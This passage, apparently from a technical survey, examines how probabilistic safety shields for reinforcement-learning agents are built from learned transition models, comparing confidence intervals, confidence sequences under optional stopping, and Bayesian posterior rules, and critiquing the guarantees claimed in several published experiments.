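Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities. A second used maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the observed frequencies. The other two used Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%, one with a known graph and one with only p_min.

The agents managed a media buffer, crossed a grid with bombs, or collected coins as Pacman while a ghost chased them. Each environment had two variants. The required probability of obeying the rule was 50% in both media tasks, 50% and 99% in the two grid tasks, 95% in standard Pacman, and 50% in a slippery version where one move in ten goes astray. The team drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator, repeated training with three random seeds, and evaluated safety on 15 episodes.

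The maximum-likelihood shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman, while earning high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the program could build them. They earned lower rewards with little data, but approached the known-model shield as the number of samples increased.

In slippery Pacman, the program could not build a robust shield from the smallest samples because the intervals were so wide that even the most careful policy had a worst-case risk above the permitted 50%. The shield without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could rule out unseen transitions. Getting no shield may be inconvenient for a designer, but it makes the lack of data obvious, whereas the maximum-likelihood method returns a shield from any amount of data.

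These experiments are too small to confirm the guarantee by themselves. Even if none of the 45 episodes from three seeds had a violation, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation probability would be 6.4%, which is above the 5% allowed in Pacman and far above the 1% allowed in the stricter grid task. Three seeds also can't show whether the learned sets fail to contain the true model less than 5% of the time. The proof is the evidence for those numbers. The experiments are more informative about the loss of reward and about the failures of the maximum-likelihood shield, which are large enough to detect.

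The guarantee also depends on how the samples are collected. The team used a simulator to try every action in every state, including dangerous ones, a chosen number of times before shielded training began. An agent that gathers data under its own shield cannot do this, and if it recomputes the intervals as data arrive, the stated confidence no longer holds without a correction.

### Shields from a fixed data set

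Sometimes there is no simulator, only a record of how an earlier policy behaved. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds shields for this case from Hoeffding intervals, a union bound with a total delta of 0.1 and a known graph. The rule is to reach a target state without entering an unsafe one. The shield tests the worst-case risk from the current state onward and ignores risk already taken, so unlike a violation budget, it doesn't cap the total risk. If no action passes, the shield allows the safest ones, as Brorholt and colleagues' shield does.

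The paper combines this shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods for finding a policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the one that produced the data. A common version keeps the old policy where there is little data, which helps only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version removes blocked actions from the old policy as well and divides their probability equally among the permitted actions.

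The team tested the method on four benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With small data sets, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones, on average and over the ten worst runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. With large data sets, their results generally converged. More data could make the shielded version of the old policy worse, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the same fixed threshold.

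The formal guarantee probably doesn't explain the gains on small data sets. One benchmark uses random MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four next states per action, or up to 800 transitions. The Hoeffding half-width is about 0.70 after ten visits to a state-action pair and falls to the 20% threshold only after about 121. Before then, any action that could lead straight into a trap fails the test. In states where every action fails, the shield uses its fallback rule, and the safety theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that some action always passes. The results show that ranking actions by their worst case is useful when data are scarce, but they provide little evidence about whether the 90% confidence is correct.

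### Where the interval is centred

According to the paper's appendix, the intervals are not centred on the observed frequency. The implementation starts from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to several outcomes, and uses the mode, or highest point, of the posterior. If an action has m possible next states and the prior has the same parameter alpha for each, the centre is:

(k + alpha − 1) / (n + m · (alpha − 1))

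This estimate equals k/n only when alpha is 1, the flat prior. The experiments used 2, 5 or 10, depending on the benchmark. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, which the paper cites for this estimate, used 10. An alpha of 10 adds nine imaginary visits to every possible next state, which pulls the interval's centre towards 1/m. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between the true probability and k/n, so it doesn't justify an interval of the same width around a different centre.

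The interval's coverage can be zero. Suppose an action has eight possible next states, one of which has a true probability of 90%, and the agent has tried the action 72 times. Let alpha be 10 and tau be 0.1/4,800, as before. Even if all 72 tries led to that state, the centre would be 81/144, or 56%. The half-width is 28%, so the upper bound is at most 84.5% and the interval always misses the true probability. The shift shrinks faster than the half-width as data accumulate, but after 1,000 tries the interval still misses about 0.45% of the time, while the union bound allows at most 0.002%.

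If the bad outcome is less likely than 1/m, the prior raises its estimated probability and the shield becomes more cautious. If the bad outcome, or a transition towards danger, is more likely than 1/m, the prior lowers the estimate and the shield may allow actions that are too risky. The prior happens to fit well in some environments, such as those where ghosts choose uniformly among their moves, because it pulls the estimates towards equal probabilities. But a frequentist guarantee is supposed to hold in every environment, and with an alpha above 1 the stated confidence of 90% doesn't follow from the proof.

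*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* also prints an incorrect formula for covering the whole model. It divides the half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability. With the paper's error rate of 0.01 and a model with 4,800 transitions, the printed formula gives a half-width of about 0.00001 after 1,000 visits, which is far too narrow for the stated guarantee. The offline shielding paper correctly divides the error probability, so only the centre of its intervals needs repair. The designer can move the centre back to k/n, or keep the prior and widen each interval by the distance between its centre and k/n, which the program can calculate from the counts.

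## Why does a bound that is valid once fail over a whole learning run?

A Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding interval is valid at its stated confidence level if the designer fixes the number of trials in advance and computes the interval once. A shield that learns during the run meets neither condition. The program recomputes the intervals repeatedly, and any of them may miss the true probability. The number of visits behind each interval is also random, because earlier outcomes influence which actions the agent tries next.

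### Looking again and again

Medical statisticians studied repeated testing because investigators like to check a trial's results before it ends. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a researcher who tests after every observation will find an effect that isn't there. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their results for binary data by simulation. With a fair coin and a test at the 5% level after every flip, the test had wrongly rejected fairness in about 17% of runs by flip 50, 23% by flip 100 and 26% by flip 150.

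Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the error rates for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks:

| Number of 5% tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

These rates are higher than those for coin flips, mainly because coin flips give whole-number counts, and a nominal 5% test on such counts usually has a true error rate below 5%.

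For a shield, the dangerous error is an upper bound that is too low. Suppose theta is 5% and the true slip probability when running is slightly above 5%, so the shield should never permit running. The program recomputes the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound after every run. The bound drops below 5% after 59 runs with no slips, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. The chance that the bound has dropped below 5% at least once is 4.8% by run 59, 7.5% by run 93 and 10.6% by run 153, which is more than twice the stated 5% error.

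If a bound that is valid once is checked again and again without limit, the probability that it is wrong at least once tends to one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. After any fixed number of trials n, the gap between the observed and expected number of failures, divided by its standard deviation, lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. But over a whole run, the largest deviations of this ratio from zero grow like sqrt(2 ln ln n), which has no upper limit, so the ratio eventually crosses any fixed threshold with probability one.

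The growth is extremely slow. The expression sqrt(2 ln ln n) reaches 1.96 at about 900 trials and 2.5 at about eight billion. For the Hoeffding intervals in the 4,800-transition example, each with an error probability of about 0.002%, it overtakes the half-width only after roughly e^96,000 trials, even for a probability of one half, and no shield will run that long. In practice, the damage occurs early in the run, when the error probability multiplies as it does in Pocock's table.

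### Why dividing delta by the number of updates is not enough

The obvious correction is to give each of K updates an error probability of delta/K. With ten updates and a total of 5%, each gets 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary because successive updates share most of their data. Pocock calculates that 1.06% per update is enough, and the statistician Klim McPherson had arrived at 1.07% in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Both corrections require knowing the number of updates in advance.

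None of this accounts for random visit counts. Suppose the designer schedules a single update at the end of training, so no division is needed. The agent practises running up to 153 times, but moves on to other actions as soon as the upper bound drops below 5%. The program then computes the bound once from the agent's record. In the example above, that bound is too low in 10.6% of cases, the same rate as if the program had checked it after every run.

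The fixed-sample guarantee covers each n separately, so the chance of a miss is at most 5% after 59 runs and also at most 5% after 93. It does not cover an n that depends on the outcomes, as it does here because the agent stops when its record looks too good. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, state that, in general, a fixed-time bound is invalid when the sample size depends on the data.

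When an action looks safer than it is because of a lucky record, the shield permits it, and the resulting data tend to correct the error. But an agent may stop taking an action because it has found a better reward elsewhere or because its exploration bonus has run out. A guarantee for any agent therefore has to hold however n is chosen.

### A union bound over every possible count

One fix is to make the interval hold for all sample sizes n at once. There are infinitely many sample sizes, so the error probabilities must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A common choice is to give sample size n an error probability of 6 · delta/(pi² · n²). These probabilities add up to delta, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals pi²/6.

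In the earlier example of 200 trials without a failure, the one-look upper bound was 1.49% for a delta of 5%. The share of delta for n = 200 is less than one millionth, which raises the Clopper-Pearson bound to about 6.8%.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) applies a union bound of this kind to an agent that must keep its long-run average costs within limits. It calls an algorithm delta-safe if, with probability at least 1 − delta, the policy it executes satisfies every cost limit at all time steps. Because this probability covers all time steps together, delta is an upper limit on the chance of executing even one unsafe policy in the whole run.

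The C-UCRL algorithm is given the transition probabilities but has to learn the rewards and costs. In each episode, it first runs a baseline policy for a fixed number of steps to gather data. It then searches for the policy with the highest reward, using the upper ends of the intervals for both rewards and costs, which makes its estimates optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. It runs this policy for more steps in each successive episode.

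With S states, A actions, m costs and N visits to a state-action pair by time t, every interval has this half-width:

half-width = sqrt( ln( S · A · (m + 1) · pi² · t³ / (3 · delta) ) / (2N) )

The factor t³ corrects both problems. For one pair, one quantity and one possible value of N, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of error to 6 · delta / (S · A · (m + 1) · pi² · t³). Summing over the t possible values of N cancels one factor of t, and summing over all pairs and quantities cancels S · A · (m + 1). This leaves 6 · delta / (pi² · t²), which sums to delta over all times t.

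This means that, with 1,600 state-action pairs, one cost and a delta of 0.1, an interval at step one million needs about 4.8 times as many visits as a one-look Hoeffding interval of the same width. The theorem also assumes that the baseline policy is safe, since the proof covers only the policies that the algorithm computes. The optimisation may have no solution at first, in which case Zheng and Ratliff suggest running the baseline for longer.

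C-UCRL assumes known transitions, so it isn't a shield for an unknown MDP. But the same calculation would work for transition probabilities, since an observed frequency is also an average of numbers between 0 and 1.

### A confidence sequence from a fair bet

The union bound treats the possible sample sizes as if they were unrelated, although the record after 201 trials is nearly the same as the record after 200. A confidence sequence exploits this overlap. The two guarantees differ in where "for every n" stands, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out:

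Fixed-sample interval: for every n, P(C_n contains q) ≥ 1 − delta

Confidence sequence: P(for every n, C_n contains q) ≥ 1 − delta

*Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2022) traces the underlying idea to the mathematician Jean Ville, who in 1939 defined a martingale as the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. The derivation for a single failure probability takes four steps.

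1. **Bet against one candidate.** A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and doubts that the failure probability is q. She bets as if it were p. Each failure multiplies her wealth by p/q, and each success multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If q is the truth, the expected multiplier is q · p/q + (1 − q) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) = p + 1 − p = 1. Her wealth is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. It equals the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under p divided by their probability under q.

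2. **Spread the stake over all alternatives.** She doesn't know which p to use, so she divides her stake evenly over all values between 0 and 1. A mixture of martingales is still a martingale. After k failures in n trials, integrating over p gives her total wealth:

   M_n(q) = 1 / ( (n + 1) · P(k failures in n trials | q) )

3. **Limit her luck.** Ville's inequality limits how often a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/delta. Suppose she stops playing at the moment she reaches that amount. The game is fair, so her expected wealth is still at most 1. If she reached 1/delta with a probability above delta, her expected wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible.

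4. **Discard the candidates she has beaten.** After each trial the program removes every q for which M_n(q) is at least 1/delta. The true q is ever removed with probability at most delta, however long the run.

The confidence sequence therefore consists of every q under which the observed number of failures has a probability above delta/(n + 1). After n trials without a failure, that probability is (1 − q)^n, so the upper bound is:

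1 − (delta/(n + 1))^(1/n)

With 200 clean trials and a delta of 5%, this is about 4.1%, compared with 6.8% for the union bound.

The gambler must choose her bets before she sees the outcomes. Kirschner and colleagues warn against replacing the mixture with the p that best fits the data, because the result is no longer a martingale. After a single trial the best-fitting p is 0 or 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − q) after a success and 1/q after a failure. Its expected value is 2, so the game is no longer fair. She can use an estimate from the earlier trials alone, since it doesn't depend on the outcome she is betting on.

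A confidence sequence remains valid when the number of visits is random. The outcomes of all future attempts at running can be pictured as a deck of cards printed in advance. The agent decides when to turn over the next card, but it can't change what is printed there. The sequence's guarantee covers every number of cards at once, including the number the agent has turned over when it stops. This argument requires q to be the same on every visit, so the guarantee fails if rain makes the ledge more slippery and the state doesn't record the weather.

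### How the price grows

The bound is wider because the gambler doesn't know in advance which alternative will be useful. If she puts her whole stake on p = 0, her wealth after n clean trials is 1/(1 − q)^n, and the upper bound is 1 − delta^(1/n). This is the same as the one-look bound of 1.49%, but it holds at all times. However, she loses her whole stake at the first failure, and after that the data can never tighten the bound again.

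A compromise is available when only the upper bound matters, as it often does for a failure probability. To test a candidate q, the gambler divides her stake evenly over the values of p below q and ignores those above it. For 200 clean trials this gives an upper bound of 2.2%. These are the bounds for longer clean records, all with a delta of 5%:

| Method | 200 trials | 2,000 trials | 20,000 trials |
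|---|---|---|---|
| One look, Clopper-Pearson | 1.49% | 0.150% | 0.0150% |
| Confidence sequence, stake spread below q | 2.2% | 0.225% | 0.0226% |
| Confidence sequence, stake spread from 0 to 1 | 4.1% | 0.53% | 0.064% |
| Union bound with weights 6/(pi² · n²) | 6.8% | 0.93% | 0.116% |

For clean records, the bound from the full uniform mixture is roughly 1 + ln(n + 1)/ln(1/delta) times the one-look bound. This factor is 2.7 at 200 trials and 4.3 at 20,000. For the union bound, the logarithmic term is about twice as large. If the stake is spread only over values below q, the factor stays near 1.5 until failures occur, and then it grows too.

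For a probability well away from zero, the uniform mixture gives a half-width that shrinks like sqrt(ln n / n), whereas a one-look interval shrinks like sqrt(1/n). The fastest rate a confidence sequence can sustain is sqrt(ln ln n / n), because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that any faster sequence would eventually exclude the true probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that attain this rate. Orabona and Jun do so too, and another of their methods gives an interval narrower than [0, 1] after a single observation.

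Chugg and colleagues show that some time-uniform bounds can be exactly as tight as the fixed-sample version at one sample size that the designer chooses beforehand, but are looser at other sizes. This suits a team that expects about 5,000 visits to an action but can't be sure of the number.

### From one probability to a whole MDP

An action with m possible next states works in the same way. The gambler now spreads her stake evenly over all probability distributions on the m outcomes. The confidence sequence keeps every distribution P that satisfies:

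P(observed counts | P) > delta / (number of possible count vectors)

With m possible next states, n visits can produce C(n + m − 1, m − 1) different count vectors. This is n + 1 for two next states, as before, but 20,301 for three next states and 200 visits, so the penalty grows with the number of possible next states.

The resulting set is convex but has curved edges, so the simple worst-case arithmetic for interval MDPs no longer applies. A designer who prefers intervals can run a separate two-outcome sequence for each transition. Another option is a time-uniform version of the L1 bound, which limits the total distance from the observed frequencies. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) uses such a bound for each state-action pair and combines them with a union bound to cover the whole MDP.

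The union bound over pairs or transitions is still necessary, but delta does not have to be divided further over times or updates. In the MDP with 4,800 transitions and a total delta of 0.1, showing that an unseen transition has a probability below 1% took 1,142 visits when the bound was checked only once. It takes 1,820 with a uniform-mixture sequence for each transition, and about 2,770 with the weights 6/(pi² · n²). The relative increase is smaller than in the 200-trial example because covering 4,800 transitions already requires a very small error probability for each one.

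With probability at least 1 − delta, every set in a confidence sequence contains the truth, and so does their intersection. The program can therefore keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. If the 201st trial fails after 200 clean ones, the uniform-mixture bound for the new record rises from 4.1% to about 5.2%, but the program can keep using 4.1%. With intersected sets, the worst-case risk W of an action never rises, so an action that passes the test once at a given theta and horizon will continue to pass. Intersecting fixed-sample intervals doesn't preserve their guarantee, because their separate errors accumulate.

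The disadvantage of intersecting the sets is that if an early one misses the true model, the error is permanent, whereas the newest set alone might recover. However, if the intersection ever becomes empty, that is good evidence that the environment has changed or the state leaves something out, because under the model's assumptions this happens with probability at most delta.

### The Bayesian reply

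Many Bayesians regard these corrections as unnecessary because a posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. The probability of 200 clean trials is (1 − q)^200 whether the designer planned 200 trials or the agent stopped because the record looked good. The stopping rule contributes only a factor that doesn't depend on q, and that factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested how far this argument reaches. They first repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which compared a mean of zero with a mean drawn from a normal prior. Each of 40,000 simulated experiments went on until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until there were 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of a given size, the two hypotheses occurred in just that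 proportion. The posterior odds were calibrated despite the optional stopping.

They then changed how the simulation generated its data. In an example about the effect of fertiliser on wheat, the analysis used a standard Cauchy prior for the size of the effect, but the true mean under the alternative was always 1.3 metres instead of a fresh draw from the prior. The stated odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with optional stopping, where the results of experiments that stopped early greatly overstated the evidence on average. Other fixed values gave similar results.

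De Heide and Grünwald call the first property prior calibration and the second, which the posterior lacks here, strong calibration. They accept that someone whose prior expresses real beliefs can handle optional stopping, but they object to default priors chosen for convenience. A standard Cauchy prior, for example, implies a chance of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser would add six metres to a crop two metres tall, which no farmer believes. Some default priors also change with the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior for a failure probability takes one form for a fixed number of trials and another for sampling until a fixed number of failures. If nobody has written down a learning agent's stopping rule, it isn't clear which form to use.

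The same thing happens to a shield with the Beta(1, 99) prior from the fleet example. If the true q is 1.2%, the 95% credible bound is too low after exactly 200 trials in 8.9% of data sets. If the program recomputes the bound after every trial, the bound is too low at some point in the first 200 trials in 16.4% of runs, because 150 clean trials are enough to bring it below 1.2%. By trial 295, this has happened in 21.5% of runs.

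Across a fleet whose failure probabilities follow the prior, the bound is too low for 5% of robots at any moment chosen by looking at the data. The Bayesian reply is correct in this sense. But if the program starts computing the bound before the first trial, at least 15% of the fleet will have had a bound below their true q at some point by trial 200. The 5% figure doesn't apply to the moment when a robot's bound is first too low, because finding that moment requires knowing q as well as the data.

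A claim that one robot's shield is sound from its first step to its last needs a correction to the posterior. The mixture argument provides one, since M_n(q) is the prior density at q divided by the posterior density at q. A Bayesian can reply that the shield only has to make the present decision, and that the posterior gives the right odds for each decision in turn. For a well-understood fleet this is a good answer, and a confidence sequence would block harmless actions for no benefit.

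### Confidence sequences in current shields

As of late 2026, little published work uses confidence sequences in shields. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the intervals once, from samples gathered before shielded training begins, so their guarantee covers the whole run, but the data from that run can't loosen the shield. In *RECREG* (2026), a recovery policy takes over if the program can't verify an action. The limit on risk at each step depends on the estimated transition probabilities being close to the true ones for all state-action pairs, with probability at least 1 − delta. If a program re-estimates these probabilities during the run, that delta applies to the whole run only if the probability that every estimate is close to the true value is at least 1 − delta.

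Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, come closer to a guarantee that holds over a whole learning run. Their shield keeps the agent in a set of states from which it can stay safe for N steps with high probability. They assume the transition probabilities are linear in known features, and they use self-normalised confidence bounds, a family closely related to mixture martingales. But their theorem covers only a set fixed in advance, and it requires an independent data set for each of the N steps of the backward recursion. When they reuse one data set to search for the safe set and to update the shield online, they describe the result as a practical template motivated by the theory.

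A time-uniform bound for one fixed function accounts for repeated looks, but it wouldn't be enough there, because the program estimates the expected value of a function it computed from the data. Confidence sequences for the transition probabilities of a finite MDP avoid this problem. If the sets contain the true probabilities, they cover every risk that the program might calculate from them.

Research on safe exploration outside shielding has gone further. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) proves that an agent's actions meet the safety constraints in all episodes with probability at least 1 − H · delta, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The proof uses a confidence set that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2011. Kirschner and colleagues place the 2011 work in the same tradition of mixtures.

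Other methods fix the length of the run and use a union bound. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) applies this bound to the possible failures of its estimates over a set number of episodes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) includes the planned number of episodes in the logarithm of its interval widths. However, its agent treats states as safe until the data indicate otherwise, and its theorem limits total violation instead of ruling violations out.

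## How is a shield built from a posterior over transition probabilities?

A posterior gives every model a probability, so the designer can average over the models or consider only the bad tail of the distribution, and has to decide which result to compare with theta. A confidence set doesn't show which of its models are more likely, so a shield built from one plans for the worst model in the set.

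### Updating the prior with counts

For an action with several possible next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter alpha_i for each next state i, and its density is proportional to the product of p_i^(alpha_i − 1) over all next states, where p_i is the probability of reaching state i. If each next state i occurs k_i times, the likelihood is proportional to the product of p_i^(k_i). The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters alpha_i + k_i, so the program only has to store counts.

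Let m_i be the posterior mean of p_i, and let alpha_0 be the sum of the posterior parameters. Then:

m_i = (alpha_i + k_i) / alpha_0

variance of p_i = m_i · (1 − m_i) / (alpha_0 + 1)

covariance of p_i and p_j = −m_i · m_j / (alpha_0 + 1)

Suppose all three prior parameters for creeping along the ledge are 1. The robot creeps ten times. It stays on the ledge four times and gets across six times. The posterior parameters are then 1 for falling, 5 for staying and 7 for getting across. The mean probability of a fall is 1/13, or 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Each state-action pair has its own Dirichlet distribution, which designers usually treat as independent of the others.

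### Three quantities to compare with theta

The simplest rule applies the ordinary risk recursion to the mean model, whose transition probabilities are the posterior means, and compares the resulting risk with a threshold. A second rule computes the risk under every model and compares the posterior mean of these risks with the threshold. A third uses an upper quantile of these risks instead, such as the level that the risk stays below with 95% posterior probability.

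The risk under the mean model can differ from the posterior mean of the risk. Suppose harm occurs only if the robot slips twice in a row. Each slip has the same unknown probability q, and the posterior for q is uniform between 0 and 1. The mean of q is 1/2, so the mean model gives a risk of 1/4. The true risk is q², and its posterior mean is the integral of q² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The mean model treats the two slips as independent, but a first slip is evidence that q is high, which makes a second slip more likely.

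| Quantity | Uniform posterior | After 200 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the mean model | 25% | 0.0025% |
| Posterior mean of the risk | 33% | 0.0049% |
| 95% quantile of the risk | 90% | 0.022% |

More clean data lowers all three numbers, but the posterior mean stays about twice the mean model's figure. If harm required four slips, the ratio would approach 24. The mean model can also overestimate the risk. If harm required a slip followed by a step without one, the mean model would still give 1/4, while the posterior mean would be 1/6. The two rules agree when no path uses the same state-action pair twice, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

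The rules also provide different guarantees. The mean model's risk is exact for one environment, which may not be the true one, so on its own it provides no guarantee about violations.

If environments really are drawn from the prior, the posterior mean is the probability of a violation given the data, so a shield that keeps it below theta also keeps the expected share of violations below theta. In the fleet of 10,000 robots with a Beta(1, 99) prior, about 3,311 robots had 200 clean trials. The posterior mean for each of them is 1/300, so if they all try the action once more, we should expect about 11 failures. The theta limit applies separately to each decision, like the test on V, and it fails if the prior doesn't describe the fleet.

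The posterior mean is also only an average, so a mean of 5% is compatible with a population in which the action is harmless in 95% of environments and always fatal in the rest. The quantile rule would block that action if delta were below 5%. It guarantees that the risk is at most theta with posterior probability 1 − delta, which is a Bayesian credible bound. But its cap on expected violations is looser, because it must allow for both errors (9.75% if theta and delta are both 5%, as before).

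For the last two rules, the designer must fix one policy for the steps after the action. Suppose one of two doors is deadly, with equal probability for each. The best policy for each environment has zero risk, so the average of these risks is also zero, but any policy the agent can follow has a 50% risk.

Designers can replace the quantile with other measures of the bad tail. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure to the posterior at every step of the value recursion, which generally gives a different result from applying the measure once to the total. Designers can also use the worst case over a credible set. This is usually more cautious than the quantile, and how much more depends on how they choose the set.

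### A confidence level from a mean and a variance

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the quantile rule without computing the whole distribution of the risk. They assume that the agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but does not know the transition probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. **Fix the careful policy.** The program runs the risk recursion for m steps with the posterior means and records the safest action in each state. This also gives the risk of the mean model.
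2. **Treat the risk as a random variable.** With those actions fixed, the m-step risk is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. Because the probabilities are uncertain, so is the risk.
3. **Approximate its mean and variance.** The program replaces the polynomial with a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) around the posterior means. The approximate mean is then the mean model's risk. The approximate variance V comes from the slopes of the polynomial and the Dirichlet covariances.
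4. **Turn them into a bound.** Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random variable exceeds its mean by a given amount. For a required confidence C, the bound is:

   bound = mean + sqrt( V · C / (1 − C) )

With C at 90%, the bound is three standard deviations above the mean. For two steps of creeping on the ledge, the risk is f + s · f, where f is the probability of falling and s the probability of staying. With the posterior from the ten tries, the approximate mean is 10.7% and the standard deviation 9.7 points, so the bound is about 40%. The actual 90% quantile is between 23% and 24%. The bound is so much higher because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

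The method uses two learners. The optimistic learner runs Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's long-term reward. The pessimistic learner keeps the Dirichlet counts, computes the bound for each action and permits those whose bound is at most the tolerated risk. The agent then picks a permitted action at random, favouring those with higher estimated rewards. If no action is permitted, it must take one with the lowest approximate mean risk.

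The required confidence C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so that the agent can explore more. At C = 0, the shield uses only the risk under the mean model. Because C depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried each action there, an untried action in a familiar state gets almost no safety margin, however wide its posterior.

### What happened on the bridge

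Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge between unsafe regions. Each move went in the intended direction 96% of the time and in another random direction otherwise. The agent looked two steps ahead. One version had five actions and the other had nine, including diagonal moves.

The team compared three priors. The uninformative prior had every Dirichlet parameter at 1. The weak prior had 12 for the intended direction and 1 for the others. The strong prior had 96 for the intended direction, which made its means exactly right in the five-action version. The results are averages over ten agents:

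| Prior | Tolerated risk | Episodes | Crossings / failures, 5 actions | Crossings / failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 / 54.2 | 299.1 / 173.4 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 / 417.9 | 348.9 / 523.2 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 / 32.1 | 444.7 / 38.9 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 / 0.5 | 17.6 / 14.5 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 407.4 / 14.4 | 391.7 / 15.4 |
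| Strong | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 / 1.1 | 430.0 / 2.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 / 990.5 | 367.9 / 1,119.2 |

All the cautious agents had a lower failure rate than Q-learning, but the rate depended heavily on the prior. With a tolerated risk of 1% and an uninformative prior, 28% of episodes failed in the five-action version. Near an unsafe state, no action passed the test, so the agent used the fallback rule and, with no information, picked an action at random. If that action turned out well, its estimated risk fell below the others', and the agent kept choosing it. One agent spent much of its time staying in a single square.

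In the five-action version, the weak prior led to fewer failures than the strong one, despite being less accurate. Under the weak prior, the estimated chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe square was 6.25%, while the true value was 1%, so agents using it stayed an extra square away from the edge. With nine actions, the weak prior led to about as many failures as the strong one and hardly any crossings. An inaccurate prior that happens to be cautious may therefore help in one version of a task but not in another.

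The second test was a small Pacman maze with about 4,000 states, an uninformative prior and a tolerated risk of 33%. An agent that looked two steps ahead failed 77 times in 311 episodes, and one that looked three steps ahead failed 68 times in 275. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes. The experiment stopped once the overall success rate passed 75%, so the failure rate of about 25% follows from the stopping rule. The test does measure how quickly the agents learned, but with only one agent per setting.

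Neither experiment tests the stated confidence. The paper doesn't report the schedule for C or compare any bound with the true risk. The tolerated risk covers only the next two or three steps, so it can't be compared directly with the share of failed episodes.

### Where the approximations matter

Cantelli's inequality holds for the exact mean and variance, but here both are approximations. The mean comes from the first rule, so it has the error caused by using the same unknown twice. The variance calculation leaves out the curvature of the risk polynomial.

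Suppose harm requires four slips in a row, q again has a uniform posterior, and C is 90%. The approximate mean is (1/2)^4, or 6.25%, and the approximate bound is 49.6%. But q^4 is below 49.6% only when q is below 0.839, so the bound holds with posterior probability 84% instead of the required 90%. With the exact mean and variance, Cantelli's bound would be 100%, which is valid but useless. The true 90% quantile is 65.6%.

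With two or three slips and a uniform posterior, the slack in Cantelli's inequality outweighs the errors, so the bound holds. But after a long clean record, three slips are enough to break it, with a posterior probability of about 88%.

The shield has no frequentist guarantee, and it loses its Bayesian guarantee when the approximations are poor. Mitta and colleagues prove that the approximate mean converges to the true risk and that its standardised error converges to a normal distribution, provided the agent visits all reachable state-action pairs infinitely often. A cautious agent avoids some of those pairs. The proof also covers only the limit of infinite data, but the approximations matter most at the start, when the agent has little.

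A more direct approach is to draw several thousand models from the posterior, compute the risk of the fixed policy under each, and take the mean and the quantile of the results. This removes the errors from the straight-line approximation and Cantelli's inequality, but the result still depends on the prior and has a sampling error, which the designer can make small. Each draw requires one pass of the recursion, but only over states within m steps.

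### Intervals from a set of priors

A designer who can't justify one prior can instead use many. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) describes a model by the statistician Peter Walley that includes priors with every possible mean but the same strength, which is the number of imaginary observations. Updating each prior gives a set of posteriors, and their means form an interval.

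*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* uses this idea to learn an interval MDP. Its "linearly updating intervals" come from Walter and Augustin, in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*. Each transition starts with a prior interval and a strength. After n new tries of the action, k of which led to the next state in question, the program computes:

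new lower bound = (strength · old lower bound + k) / (strength + n)

new upper bound = (strength · old upper bound + k) / (strength + n)

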